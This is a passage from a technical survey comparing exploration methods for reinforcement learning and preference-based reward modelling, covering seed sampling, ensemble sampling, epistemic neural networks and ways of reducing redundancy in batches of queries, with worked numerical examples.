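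Agents could instead draw a new environment before every step, which Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call Thompson resampling. The agents then use the latest data, but a new draw can reverse an agent's plan even without new data. Concurrent UCRL, a UCB method for teams, avoids this problem because it has no random draws, but it lacks diversity because agents with the same data all follow the same policy.

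| Method | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per agent per episode | No | Yes | Yes |
| New draw at every step (Thompson resampling) | Yes | No | Yes |
| UCB on pooled data (concurrent UCRL) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seed sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How seed sampling works

If the unknown value has a normal posterior, seed sampling works as follows:

1. At the start, each agent draws its own seed z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
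2. Before each step, the agent computes the posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ from the whole team's observations.
3. It takes μ + σz as its sample.
4. It finds the best plan under that sample and takes the first step.
5. It shares the result with the team and returns to step 2 with the same z.

Suppose an agent can take either a road of unknown value or one worth exactly 0. The prior for the unknown road has mean 0 and variance 1, observation noise has variance 1, and the agent's seed is 1.5. Its first sample is 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so it starts down the unknown road.

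A teammate then observes a value of 0.4, which raises the posterior mean to 0.2 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.71. The agent keeps its seed of 1.5, so its sample becomes 0.2 + 0.71 × 1.5 = 1.26 and it continues. If it instead drew a fresh value of −0.5, its sample would be 0.2 − 0.71 × 0.5 = −0.15, and it would turn back even though the posterior mean had risen. An agent that redraws at this point has a 39% chance of turning back.

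Evidence can still make the seeded agent turn back. A first observation below about −2.1 would be enough, as would 16 observations averaging −0.4.

When there are many unknown values, the seed is a list of random numbers, and the square root of the posterior covariance matrix replaces σ. Unknown transition probabilities have a Dirichlet posterior based on how often each outcome has occurred, and they use a different map from seed to sample. For each possible outcome, the agent draws a sequence of random numbers from an exponential distribution and keeps it fixed. To sample the probabilities, the agent adds up the first n numbers in each outcome's sequence, where n is that outcome's count, and divides each sum by the total for all outcomes.

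For example, suppose an action can lead left or right, and each outcome starts with a count of one. If the agent's first numbers are 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right, its sampled probability of going left is 0.5/2, or 25%. When someone observes a move to the left, the agent adds its second number for left. If that number is 1.0, the probability becomes 1.5/3, or 50%. The earlier numbers stay the same, so the sample changes only when the data change.

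### Refitting to perturbed data

The formula μ + σz requires an explicit posterior, but Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's other version needs only a model that the agent can refit. Each agent's seed is one draw from the prior plus a separate noise term for each observation. The agent adds the noise to the observed rewards and fits the model to these noisy rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its prior draw.

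In the road example, the fitted value after one observation is the average of the prior draw and the perturbed observation. If the prior draw is 1.5 and the noise term is 0.3, the value is (1.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 1.1. Across seeds, these values have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1/2, the same as the posterior. A second observation gets its own noise term, and the first keeps its 0.3.

Commitment is slightly weaker here because every observation adds some new randomness, although the plan never changes if no data arrive. An agent whose prior draw was 1.5 has a 3% chance of turning back after the observation of 0.4, compared with 39% for a fresh draw and zero for the formula with a fixed z.

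A fixed seed can also stop an agent that works alone from exploring. If its seed for the unknown road is −1.5, its first sample is −1.5 and it takes the other road. It then learns nothing about the unknown road, so it never tries that road, however good it is. In a team of ten with independent seeds, the chance that nobody tries the road at first is 1 in 1,024. Fixed seeds therefore suit large teams, but a single agent needs a new seed for each episode.

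### Three simulated problems

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared seed sampling with Thompson resampling and concurrent UCRL on three problems. In each, all agents worked through a single episode.

The Bipolar Chain is a row of 100 positions, and agents start in the middle. Reaching one end earns 100 points and reaching the other loses 100, but the agents don't know in advance which end is which. Every other move loses 1 point. As soon as one agent reaches either end, the whole team learns which end has the reward. Each agent has 150 moves, enough to turn back just before the wrong end and still reach the right one.

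With seed sampling, about half of the agents head for each end of the chain. When one reaches an end, the agents on the wrong side turn round. Larger teams did better because the first agent arrived sooner, when the others had gone less far. Concurrent UCRL also improved with team size. All its agents head for the nearer end, but this does no harm because reaching either end reveals which side is wrong.

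Thompson resampling did not improve even with a very large number of agents. Until one agent reaches an end, each agent in effect chooses its direction at random before every move, so it wanders around the middle. An agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching either end within 150 moves, so a team of 100 would learn the answer only about 1% of the time.

The Parallel Chains problem tests whether agents diversify their exploration. Each agent chooses one of ten chains at the start and cannot leave it. Every chain is five steps long and gives a reward only at the end. The prior mean is 0 for every chain, and the variances range from 101 to 110, so the standard deviations differ only slightly, from about 10 to 10.5. Concurrent UCRL still sends every agent to the chain with the largest variance until results come back. It needed 100,000 agents to match the regret per agent that seed sampling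 achieved with 100.

Thompson resampling did as well as seed sampling on this problem because an agent must stay on the chain it chose at the first step, even if a later sample favours another.

As in the earlier two-armed example, a UCB rule could avoid this by counting pending visits. One visit would cut a chain's variance from 110 to about 1, so the first ten agents would each take a different chain. Ten independent random draws would cover only six or seven chains on average.

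The third problem, Maximum Reward Path, requires both commitment and diversity. Agents look for the most valuable path of ten edges through a random network of 100 points, each connected to about nine others. The median edge value is 1, but one edge in 40 is worth more than 50, so crossing several low-value edges to reach a high-value one can be worthwhile. With 10,000 agents, total regret was 49.9% higher than under seed sampling for concurrent UCRL, which lacks diversity, and 191% higher for Thompson resampling, which lacks commitment.

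These comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, in which each agent draws one sample and keeps it for the whole episode. They therefore show that redrawing at every step is harmful, but not how much an agent gains from updating its sample during an episode.

### Swinging up a pole

*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018), a follow-up study, did include the single-draw method. It used a problem in which a pole hangs from a moving cart. At each step, an agent can push the cart left or right, or do nothing. The agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and fairly steady, and each push carries a small penalty. Agents must make a long series of pushes to swing the pole up before they earn any reward, so the problem requires commitment.

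The learning period was a single episode of 20 simulated seconds, or 1,000 actions. A separate agent then used the team's combined knowledge without exploring further. This agent's score rose quickly with the size of the learning team under seed sampling, but much more slowly or not at all under the single-draw method, Thompson resampling and concurrent UCRL. Updating during the episode was therefore valuable in this setting.

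These agents stored separate estimates for every state and action, which is impractical for large problems. Dimakopoulou and colleagues therefore extended the perturbed-data method to models that generalize between states. Each agent trains a value function, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. All agents train on the same observations, but each adds its own fixed noise to the rewards and starts from its own random parameters. On small versions of the two chain problems, this method performed as well or almost as well as the original seed sampling, despite starting with much less prior knowledge.

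The final test used neural networks on a harder version of the pole problem, in which the agent also had to keep the cart near the centre of its track. Each agent had 3,000 actions, or 30 simulated seconds. To save computation, the agents shared an ensemble of at most 30 networks, and each agent's seed was the number of the network it used. The agents learned to balance the pole, and larger teams earned more reward per agent. For comparison, 100 agents ran DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a value network, and took a random action 10% of the time. These agents never received any reward.

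The DQN result shows that occasional random actions are not enough for this problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed seeds, because DQN also has no representation of uncertainty. A more direct test would use the same ensemble but let agents pick a new network at every step.

### Regret bounds for concurrent Thompson sampling

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy left a theory of seed sampling's efficiency to later work. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for concurrent Thompson sampling, but they analysed the single-draw method, with agents sharing data only between episodes.

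Suppose n agents each take T steps in episodes of length H, in an environment with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithms, the expected regret per agent is at most of order

HS√(AT/n).

With a Dirichlet prior on the transition probabilities, √S replaces S. In both cases, the regret bound per agent is a tenth as large for 100 agents as for one. Up to logarithmic factors, the team's total regret has the same bound as that of a single agent that takes nT steps and can update after each episode.

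The general bound holds only if n is at most of order S²AT log(SAnT). Some limit is necessary because agents in the same episode can't learn from one another. If there is only one episode, they all draw from the prior, and adding more agents does not reduce each agent's regret. The paper gives no such limit for the Dirichlet case, although the same reasoning applies. Seed sampling is most useful when there is only one episode, a case these bounds do not address.

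Chen and colleagues also studied tasks without episodes, where the agents keep a plan until the number of times they have taken some action in some state has doubled. This is similar to the power-of-two rule in Batch Thompson Sampling. Regret per agent again falls as 1/√n. In the algorithm as written, all agents follow the same sampled plan between updates, so this result does not rely on diversity.

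Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, analysed a method closer to seed sampling. Each agent fits a value function to past rewards with random noise added. To handle larger problems, the method groups states and actions with similar long-term values into Γ blocks and learns one value per block. But agents draw new noise for every episode instead of keeping a fixed seed.

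With N agents and K episodes, the main term of the total regret bound is of order H^(5/2) Γ√(KN), so per agent it also falls as 1/√N. The bound holds for the worst environment in a broad class, while the 2022 results for single-draw sampling bound regret averaged over the prior. If the values within a block differ, the bound includes an extra loss that adding agents doesn't reduce.

Storing every observation from a large team can be impractical, so Chen, Bai and colleagues also analysed a version that keeps only the latest episode. Over K episodes, this reduces storage by a factor of K but increases the regret bound by a factor of √K. The total bound then grows in proportion to K, so the bound on average regret per episode falls only as agents are added, not as episodes accumulate.

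They tested the reduced-storage version with 1 to 50 agents. For each team size, they simulated 500 random environments and recorded the highest regret. Regret per agent fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so with 50 agents it was about a seventh of what it was with one.

Neither analysis covers a seed that stays fixed while the posterior changes during an episode. The evidence for that part of the method comes from simulations.

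### Why single comparisons do not need fixed seeds

An ordinary preference query, like a choice in Parallel Chains, has no later steps at which to change course, so independent draws work as well as fixed seeds. If every query gets its own seed, seed sampling is the same as ordinary Thompson sampling.

Keeping one seed across many queries could do harm, because double Thompson sampling with two fixed seeds would compare the responses that the same two reward models score highest on every prompt until the posterior was updated. Even after an update, the new pair of models would be drawn using the same random numbers. A labelling project that compares single responses should draw new samples for each query.

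A language model writes a response one token at a time. This doesn't affect the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues or Asghari and colleagues, where the algorithm chooses between complete responses, but commitment matters if the model explores while writing. *Parameter-space* exploration changes the model's parameters before it starts writing, while ordinary sampling adds randomness at each token. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) argues that the randomness at one token is often unrelated to that at the next, so small disturbances build up and make long chains of reasoning less coherent. Thompson resampling has a similar problem.

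In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) tested a form of posterior sampling in which different versions of a language model, drawn from a posterior over its parameters, write the responses used for training. Using several versions generally produced fewer malformed or incorrect responses than GRPO, a common training method, or methods that vary the randomness of token choices. It also produced fewer groups of responses with identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach works with human preferences.

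### Conversations and long tasks

Commitment could matter more when raters judge a whole conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) studies feedback in which a rater compares two complete conversations instead of individual replies. Its main algorithm optimizes the model's policy directly and does not sample from a posterior over rewards.

Suppose a tutoring model can explain an answer directly or lead the student to it through questions. The posterior gives direct explanation a 90% chance of being the better approach, and a conversation has six turns. If the algorithm draws a new sample at every turn, only one conversation in a million (0.1⁶) uses questions throughout, so raters almost never see that approach carried through. If the algorithm draws once per conversation, 10% of conversations use questions throughout.

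A single draw per conversation is usually enough. A conversation may last minutes, while even a fast project takes hours to update its model, so the posterior normally stays the same during it. Resampling at every turn with a fixed seed then gives the same sample as drawing once. To compare two conversations, double Thompson sampling would draw a separate reward model for each and keep it until that conversation ended.

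*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) applies this pattern with three language models. The first samples a hypothesis about the environment from the current beliefs, the second acts on that hypothesis for an episode, and the third then updates the beliefs. The system has one agent and learns from the environment's feedback, so the paper does not test coordination between agents or learning from human preferences.

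Fixed seeds have a clearer advantage in tasks that last longer than an update cycle. If an AI agent works on software for ten hours and the project updates its reward model every five hours, a single draw at the start would ignore the new data. A fresh draw halfway through could make the agent abandon a sound plan by chance. With a fixed seed, the agent could use the new data and change course only if the data justified it.

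Pooling data can also cause problems when agents serve people with different preferences. Tse, Chan and Chen (2024), in *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that seed sampling assumes all agents face the same environment. Their method estimates how similar the agents' environments are and has each agent learn mainly from those most like its own. They tested it on simulated control problems, such as pendulums in different winds. An assistant for users who want brief answers might need to give less weight to data from users who prefer detail.

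No one appears to have tested fixed seeds on human preferences over conversations or long tasks. Asghari and colleagues list multi-turn dialogue and AI agents as future extensions of their method. They suggest adding a value model that predicts later rewards, so that the algorithm can learn from actions with delayed consequences.

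## Sampling from an ensemble instead of an exact posterior

The methods described so far draw reward models from an exact posterior, but language-model experiments usually draw them from an ensemble. An ensemble contains a fixed number of reward models, so a large batch has to use each one many times.

### Why a neural reward model has no exact posterior

The hard part of computing a posterior is rescaling the probabilities, which requires a total over every possible reward model. That total had two terms in the earlier example with two candidate models, but for a network with nine billion parameters it is an integral over nine billion dimensions.

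A linear model with normally distributed noise avoids the integral because its posterior is another normal distribution, and a short formula gives the new mean and covariance after each answer. No such formula exists for a neural network, or even for a linear reward model when raters' answers follow the Bradley-Terry curve.

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) discusses two standard approximations to the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameters. It works badly if the posterior has several peaks, and its covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. For nine billion parameters, the matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁹ different entries. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the parameter space at random and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but it needs a lot of computation.

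### How ensemble sampling works

Lu and Van Roy propose keeping a set of M plausible models:

1. Draw M models from the prior.
2. Before each choice, pick one of the models at random, each with probability 1/M.
3. Choose the option that is best under that model.
4. When the answer arrives, update all M models, adding separate random noise to the answer for each one.

Step 4 uses the same idea as the perturbed-data version of seed sampling, but the algorithm picks a new ensemble member for each query, while a concurrent agent keeps the same one.

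If the model is linear and all the queries are fixed in advance, each member is an exact, independent draw from the posterior. In practice, the queries depend on the members, so the noise in one member affects the data that all of them receive later. The ensemble then only approximates the posterior, and this dependence has made the method hard to analyse.

### Many heads on one body

A hundred full copies of a nine-billion-parameter reward model would have 900 billion parameters. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general design that can use far fewer parameters. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the index z, and its predictions vary with z where more data could change them. In an ordinary ensemble, z is the number of the member to use.

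Versions that need less compute share most of the network. A language model without its word-prediction layer forms the shared body, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. Many small networks, called heads, each turn those features into a score. Each head has a trained part and a random part, the prior network, which stays fixed. To draw a reward model, the algorithm picks a head at random and adds the outputs of its two parts. Asghari and colleagues built a 100-head reward model this way, and the heads increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

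The saving has a drawback, because all the heads use the same features. If a correct proof and one with a subtle error have identical features, each head scores the two proofs equally. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about which one raters prefer.

Osband and colleagues also introduce the epinet, whose index is a list of random numbers instead of a head number. A small network combines this list with the features, and its output adjusts the main model's prediction. Each new index gives a different model, so the number of members isn't fixed, although two draws can give very similar models.

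### How many different models a batch contains

If a batch makes B independent draws from M members, the expected number of different members is M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^B).

| Members | Different models in a batch of 32 | Different models in a batch of 1,000 | Average queries per member in a batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | 19.9 | 30 | 33 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.5 | 632 | 1 |

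An ensemble of 100 models is therefore close to exact sampling for a batch of 32, where exact sampling would use 32 different models, but far from it for a batch of 1,000.

Double Thompson sampling draws two ensemble members per query, so with 100 members, each one helps choose about 20 queries in a batch of 1,000. Pairs repeat much less often because there are 4,950 possible pairs. If all are equally likely, the batch contains about 906 different ones. Ten members form only 45 pairs, so each pair comes up about 22 times in a batch of the same size.

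A small ensemble can also miss a possibility altogether. Suppose the posterior gives a 5% chance that raters prefer shorter responses. With exact sampling, about 50 of 1,000 draws would be models that favour shorter responses. But an ensemble of ten independently drawn members has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no such model, and drawing a larger batch from the same ten would not help. With 100 members, that chance falls to 0.6%.

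### When sharing a member does harm

An ensemble member always ranks the same response first given the same prompt and candidates. Language-model projects mostly use different prompts, so two queries that use the same member are seldom identical. They may still be redundant, depending on how that member differs from the rest of the ensemble.

If an ensemble member differs only by giving longer responses higher scores, all its queries test whether raters prefer length. In the earlier example of two reward models that disagreed about length, about eleven answers settled which was right. Ten queries per member would therefore be reasonable, but most of a hundred would be wasted. With 100 members, Anthropic's 4,400 comparisons per update would give each member 44.

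Sharing does little harm if a member differs from the others in many unrelated ways. For example, suppose the member gives higher scores to commented code and to dry humour. A coding prompt then tests the first preference and a request for a joke tests the second, so the two answers provide separate information.

Counting ensemble members can't distinguish these cases. The project team needs to know whether, under the ensemble's joint predictions, the answer to one query helps predict the answer to another.

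### Marginal and joint predictions

A marginal prediction gives the probability of each answer to a single query, while a joint prediction gives the probability of each combination of answers to several queries.

Suppose two queries have different prompts, and each compares a longer response with a shorter one. In ensemble A, half the members give a 90% chance that the rater picks the longer response in both queries, and the other half give 10% in both. In ensemble B, a quarter of the members predict 90% for both, a quarter 10% for both, a quarter 90% then 10%, and a quarter 10% then 90%. Both ensembles give a 50% chance that the longer response wins each query, but their joint predictions differ:

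| Answers to the two queries | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, longer | 41% | 25% |
| Longer, shorter | 9% | 25% |
| Shorter, longer | 9% | 25% |
| Shorter, shorter | 41% | 25% |

If the longer response wins the first query, ensemble A's predicted probability that the longer response wins the second rises from 50% to 82%, while ensemble B's stays at 50%. The second query is therefore partly redundant for A but not for B. A rule that scores each query separately cannot detect this, even if it measures disagreement between members, because the members' predictions for each query are equally spread out in both ensembles.

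Joint predictions also distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among raters. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, give the example of two coins. One is known to be fair, while the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but only the second coin's first toss reveals how it will land next. The equivalent test for preferences is to jointly predict two raters' answers to the same query.

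*The Neural Testbed* measures the quality of both kinds of prediction. Small random networks generate classification problems, and each method trains on some of the data. The benchmark then compares the method's predictions with those of the network that generated the data, first for one label and then for ten labels together. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Error for one label | Error for ten labels together |
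|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| A Markov chain Monte Carlo method | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network, even on joint predictions. Adding prior networks reduced the joint error by about a quarter without improving the marginal error. The Monte Carlo method did best but took orders of magnitude more computation, even on these small problems.

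Better joint predictions are also associated with better decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves that many decision problems require accurate joint predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested the link on a bandit problem with 1,000 arms and 50,000 steps. The correlation between performance and prediction quality was 0.73 for joint predictions and −0.01 for marginal ones. The comparison covers only six kinds of model, each run several times, so 0.73 is a rough figure. The models also updated after every step, so the experiment doesn't show how much joint predictions matter in large batches.

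Joint predictions are harder to test when inputs have many dimensions, because randomly chosen inputs are rarely related. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compared the best possible model for a simple problem with one that always predicted 50%. With five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 labels weren't enough to produce a twofold difference in their errors. The paper's solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all the test inputs from those two. Ten labels were then enough to tell the models apart.

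This result may not mean that queries on randomly chosen prompts are seldom redundant, because the inputs in that problem were random vectors. Real responses share traits such as length and tone, which can link the answers to very different prompts. None of these tests used a reward model fitted to human preferences.

### How large an ensemble theory requires

Lu and Van Roy gave a bound for linear bandits in which the required ensemble size grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. But the constants are large. With ten arms and 100,000 steps, keeping the extra loss per step below a tenth of the gap between the best and worst arms would take about 88,000 members.

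The proof also contained an error. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, explain that it compared the ensemble's choices with those Thompson sampling would make from the ensemble's data. Thompson sampling would have collected different data if it had run by itself, so its regret could have been different. Qin and colleagues proved the first rigorous bound, for regret averaged over the prior. For this bound to match Thompson sampling's, the ensemble needs on the order of KT/d members for K arms, T steps and d features. With 1,000 arms, 10,000 steps and 100 features, that is about 100,000 members, or ten for every step.

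Later work reduced the required ensemble size to about d log T, regardless of the number of arms. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proved that this size is enough for a regret bound of order d^(5/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) improved the bound to d^(3/2)√T, the same as for Thompson sampling.

Janz and colleagues also show that an ensemble with d/2 or fewer members can be too small. On some d-dimensional problems, its regret has at least a 50% chance of growing in proportion to the number of steps. In their example, the algorithm can choose any vector up to a fixed length. It always follows one member's weights, and the members' initial weights span at most d/2 dimensions. Every choice therefore stays within that span, and the algorithm never learns about a best direction outside it.

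Refreshing the noise allows smaller ensembles. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps all the answers but redraws every member's noise when the amount of data in some direction has roughly doubled since the last redraw. With d features and T steps, it needs about d log d + d log log T members. In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 steps, 178 members had about the same regret as 553 under the older method. Janz and colleagues' theorem includes a factor of 2,000 that would require about 1.1 million members here, so the proven sizes can be far larger than necessary.

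Hwang and Oh's trigger depends only on which options the algorithm has chosen, not on the answers. A project could therefore refresh its ensemble mid-batch and use more than M different models before any answers arrive. For a neural reward model, this would take extra computation to retrain the heads on the existing data. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that every answer arrives before the next choice.

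These results do not justify using 100 heads on a large language model. With 4,096 features, the d/2 limit is 2,048 members, and d log T is about 57,000 for a million labels. However, the example behind the d/2 limit doesn't apply directly to preference queries, because the candidate responses come from a language model and so the data are not confined to directions the ensemble already contains. The number of features may also overstate the problem if raters' preferences depend on only a few of them. Still, 100 linear heads can differ in at most 99 dimensions, so they can't represent uncertainty about all 4,096 features at once.

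### When members grow alike

All ensemble members train on nearly the same data, so their predictions should converge where there are many answers. But it would be a problem if they also converged where there are few. A hundred members that behave like ten would limit the variety in a batch about as much as a ten-member ensemble would, and drawing from them more often would not help.

Different starting weights do not reliably prevent this. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, ensembles that differed only in their starting weights performed much like a single network on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks. Ensembles with prior networks did far better on the tasks that required exploration.

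Prior networks help because training can't remove their random differences directly. Suppose the data show that one response should score one point above another. If one head's prior network gives a gap of 0.6 and another's gives −0.5, their trained parts learn to add 0.4 and 1.5, so both heads predict the correct gap of 1. On an unfamiliar prompt, the trained parts may add almost nothing, so the heads still disagree.

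In *The Neural Testbed*, prior networks helped most when there was little training data. Their advantage also grew with the number of labels predicted together, which suggests that they matter more for larger batches. The scale of their random outputs needs tuning. If it is too small, the heads may still make similar predictions, and if it is too large, their predictions may keep differing even where the data have nearly settled the answer.

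Another remedy is to train each member on a different random subset of the comparisons, a form of bootstrapping. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues recommend this kind of variation when labels are noisy and some inputs are much noisier than others, which is often true of preferences. Adding normal noise to a rater's choice makes little sense because the choice has only two possible values.

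An epinet can provide variety with fewer parameters than a large ensemble. Osband and colleagues added one to an image classifier and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The combined model made much better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. Its marginal predictions were about as good as the original classifier's.

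The evidence on language models is less consistent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study that found ensembles ineffective for language models. In the paper's own experiments with BERT, an early language model, ensembles helped choose which examples to label, and an epinet did as well with less computation. On one task, judging whether one sentence followed from another, the epinet version needed half the labels to match a model trained on all of them. But the algorithm picked the examples it was most uncertain about instead of sampling from a posterior, and the task did not involve human preferences between responses.

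## When a batch of sampled queries is redundant, and how to spread it

If the answer to one query in a batch helps predict the answer to another, the reward model learns less from the second. A team can estimate this overlap before sending the batch, but researchers disagree about whether Thompson sampling needs an additional method to avoid it.

### Measuring redundancy

The information gain of a set of queries is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model from their answers. For a Gaussian process, or a linear model with normally distributed noise, Nava and colleagues give it as

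½ ln det(I + K/s²).

Here K is the matrix of posterior covariances between the values that the queries measure, s² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The result is in nats. A fair coin toss gives 0.693 nats of information, or one bit. A batch's redundancy is the sum of its queries' separate gains minus its joint gain.

Suppose each query measures a weighted sum of features. The weights have independent priors with variance 1, each query's feature vector has length 1, and the noise variance is 1. One query provides ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, of information about the weights. A second query whose feature vector is at right angles to the first adds another 0.347, so the redundancy is zero. If the second query is identical to the first, the joint gain is ½ ln 3, or 0.549, so the second adds only 0.203 and the redundancy is 0.144. A near-copy adds only slightly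 more, 0.233 if the two weighted sums have a correlation of 0.9.

Noise makes repetition less wasteful. With a noise variance of 10, the first query gains 0.0477 nats and an identical second one adds 0.0435, because one noisy answer leaves most of the question open. But the losses still build up when a batch contains many copies:

| Noise variance | Gain from the first query (nats) | Second copy, as a share of the first | Tenth copy | Hundredth copy |
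|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 58% | 14% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.112 | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.0477 | 91% | 54% | 10% |

The middle row is a rough guide to preference labels. When two responses have nearly equal scores, a Bradley-Terry choice gives about as much information on the score gap as a direct measurement with a noise variance of 4. Two or three copies of a query therefore lose little information, but a hundred copies provide only about 15% of the information in a hundred unrelated queries.

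The percentages depend on the ratio of noise to remaining uncertainty. If earlier answers have cut the variance from 1 to 0.1, a noise variance of 1 has the same effect as 10 in the table. Repeating a query a few times is therefore most wasteful early in a project, when each answer could still change the model a lot.

Raters' choices are binary, so an exact calculation uses the ensemble's joint predictions instead of this formula. In the previous section's example, ensembles A and B gave the same prediction for each query separately, but the pair of queries has a redundancy of 0.22 nats under A and none under B.

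### Adding imagined answers

Kandasamy and colleagues, who consider Thompson sampling's randomness sufficient, tested it against a scheme that uses imagined answers. For a batch, the scheme works as follows:

1. Draw a function from the posterior and choose its highest point as the next query.
2. Pretend that the answer equals the current prediction for that query.
3. Update the posterior on the imagined answer. The predictions stay the same, but the uncertainty around the query shrinks.
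4. Repeat until the batch is full, and discard the imagined answers when the real ones arrive.

One possible reason this brought no improvement is that imagined answers affect Thompson sampling and UCB differently. Less uncertainty about an option always lowers its score under a UCB rule, but under Thompson sampling it can make the favourite more likely to win again.

Suppose option A has a predicted value of 1, option B has a predicted value of 0, and both predictions and the noise have variance 1. Thompson sampling picks A 76% of the time. After one imagined answer about A, it picks A 79% of the time, and after ten, 83%. An imagined answer about B also makes A more likely. The scheme therefore discourages repeating an option that is unlikely to be the best, but it can encourage repeating the one that is most likely to be.

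This method requires one posterior update per query, which takes little computation for a Gaussian process. For a neural reward model, it could mean retraining the ensemble thousands of times per batch. The project would also have to train on fractional labels, such as 73%, that no real rater could give.

### Draws that repel each other

Nava and colleagues argue instead that independent draws can produce redundant batches. Their algorithm, DPP-TS, uses a determinantal point process, which chooses sets at random but seldom puts similar items together. It multiplies the probability that Thompson sampling would draw a given batch by det(I + K/s²), then rescales the results to add up to one. The determinant equals e raised to twice the joint information gain, so each extra nat of gain multiplies a batch's weight by about 7.4.

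Nobody can list every possible batch, so DPP-TS improves one batch step by step:

1. Start with a random batch.
2. Pick one of its queries at random, and draw a possible replacement by ordinary Thompson sampling.
3. Calculate the determinant with and without the replacement.
4. If the determinant rises, accept the replacement. If it falls, accept with a probability equal to the new determinant divided by the old one.
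5. Repeat until the distribution of batches settles down.

Suppose three separate options have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of being best, each with a posterior variance of 1. In a batch of two, plain Thompson sampling picks the same option twice 46% of the time. DPP-TS does so 45% of the time if the noise variance is 4, 39% if it is 1, and 0.02% if it is 0.0001. DPP-TS spreads a batch less when feedback is noisier, so it would differ little from plain Thompson sampling on small batches of noisy preference queries.

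Each step needs a posterior draw and a determinant, and a large batch needs many steps. Ren and Li (2024) object in *TS-RSR* that the computation needed for sampling grows exponentially with the batch size. The step-by-step procedure avoids enumerating batches, but stopping it early gives only an approximation. With 1,000 steps and a batch of 100, for example, each position gets about ten proposed replacements.

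### Why the two results differ

The theoretical case for DPP-TS is a lower bound on regret than the one for plain Thompson sampling. After T batches of B queries, Nava and colleagues bound the expected simple regret of plain Thompson sampling by

C₁/(TB) + √(C₂βγ/(TB)),

where γ is the largest information gain possible from TB queries, β grows logarithmically, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For DPP-TS, they subtract a positive term, C₃/T. The proof covers a variant that draws the first query of each batch by ordinary Thompson sampling, which performed the same in their tests.

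A smaller upper bound on regret doesn't prove that regret is lower. The size of C₃ also depends on the noise, because C₃ comes from the extra weight that DPP-TS gives to uncertain queries. If the posterior variance is at most 1, that weight varies by at most 25% for the last query in a batch when the noise variance is 4, but can vary 10,000-fold when it is 0.0001. The theoretical advantage is therefore likely to be small when raters are noisy.

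The experiments also tested different things:

| | Kandasamy and colleagues | Nava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the posterior updates | After every answer | After every batch |
| Queries out at once | More than 20 in some tests | 5 in several tests |
| Diversity method | Imagined answers | DPP-TS |
| Effect on simple regret | None, or slightly worse | None, or better |

Updating after every answer changes the posterior between draws, which already adds some variety. Nava and colleagues also compared DPP-TS with Thompson sampling that uses imagined answers, and DPP-TS nearly always matched or beat it. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, because imagined answers may add little to Thompson sampling even if draws that repel each other help.

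Nava and colleagues tested DPP-TS on taxi requests in Porto. They divided the city into 64 blocks and sent taxis to five of them each day, learning about demand only in those five. DPP-TS had lower simple regret than plain Thompson sampling. In their tests on one-dimensional functions, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the prior variance is 1, an identical second query then provides 8% as much information as the first, compared with 82% in the rough guide for preference labels. These tests therefore favour diversity much more than a labelling project with the same batch size would.

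Projects also send hundreds or thousands of queries at once, and neither team tested batches that large. Noise makes repeated queries less redundant, but a large batch can contain so many copies of a query that even noisy answers become redundant.

### Choosing a batch for its information

A project could drop the random draws and choose the batch with the greatest joint information gain. Finding the best such batch is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method works in every case. A greedy method is much cheaper:

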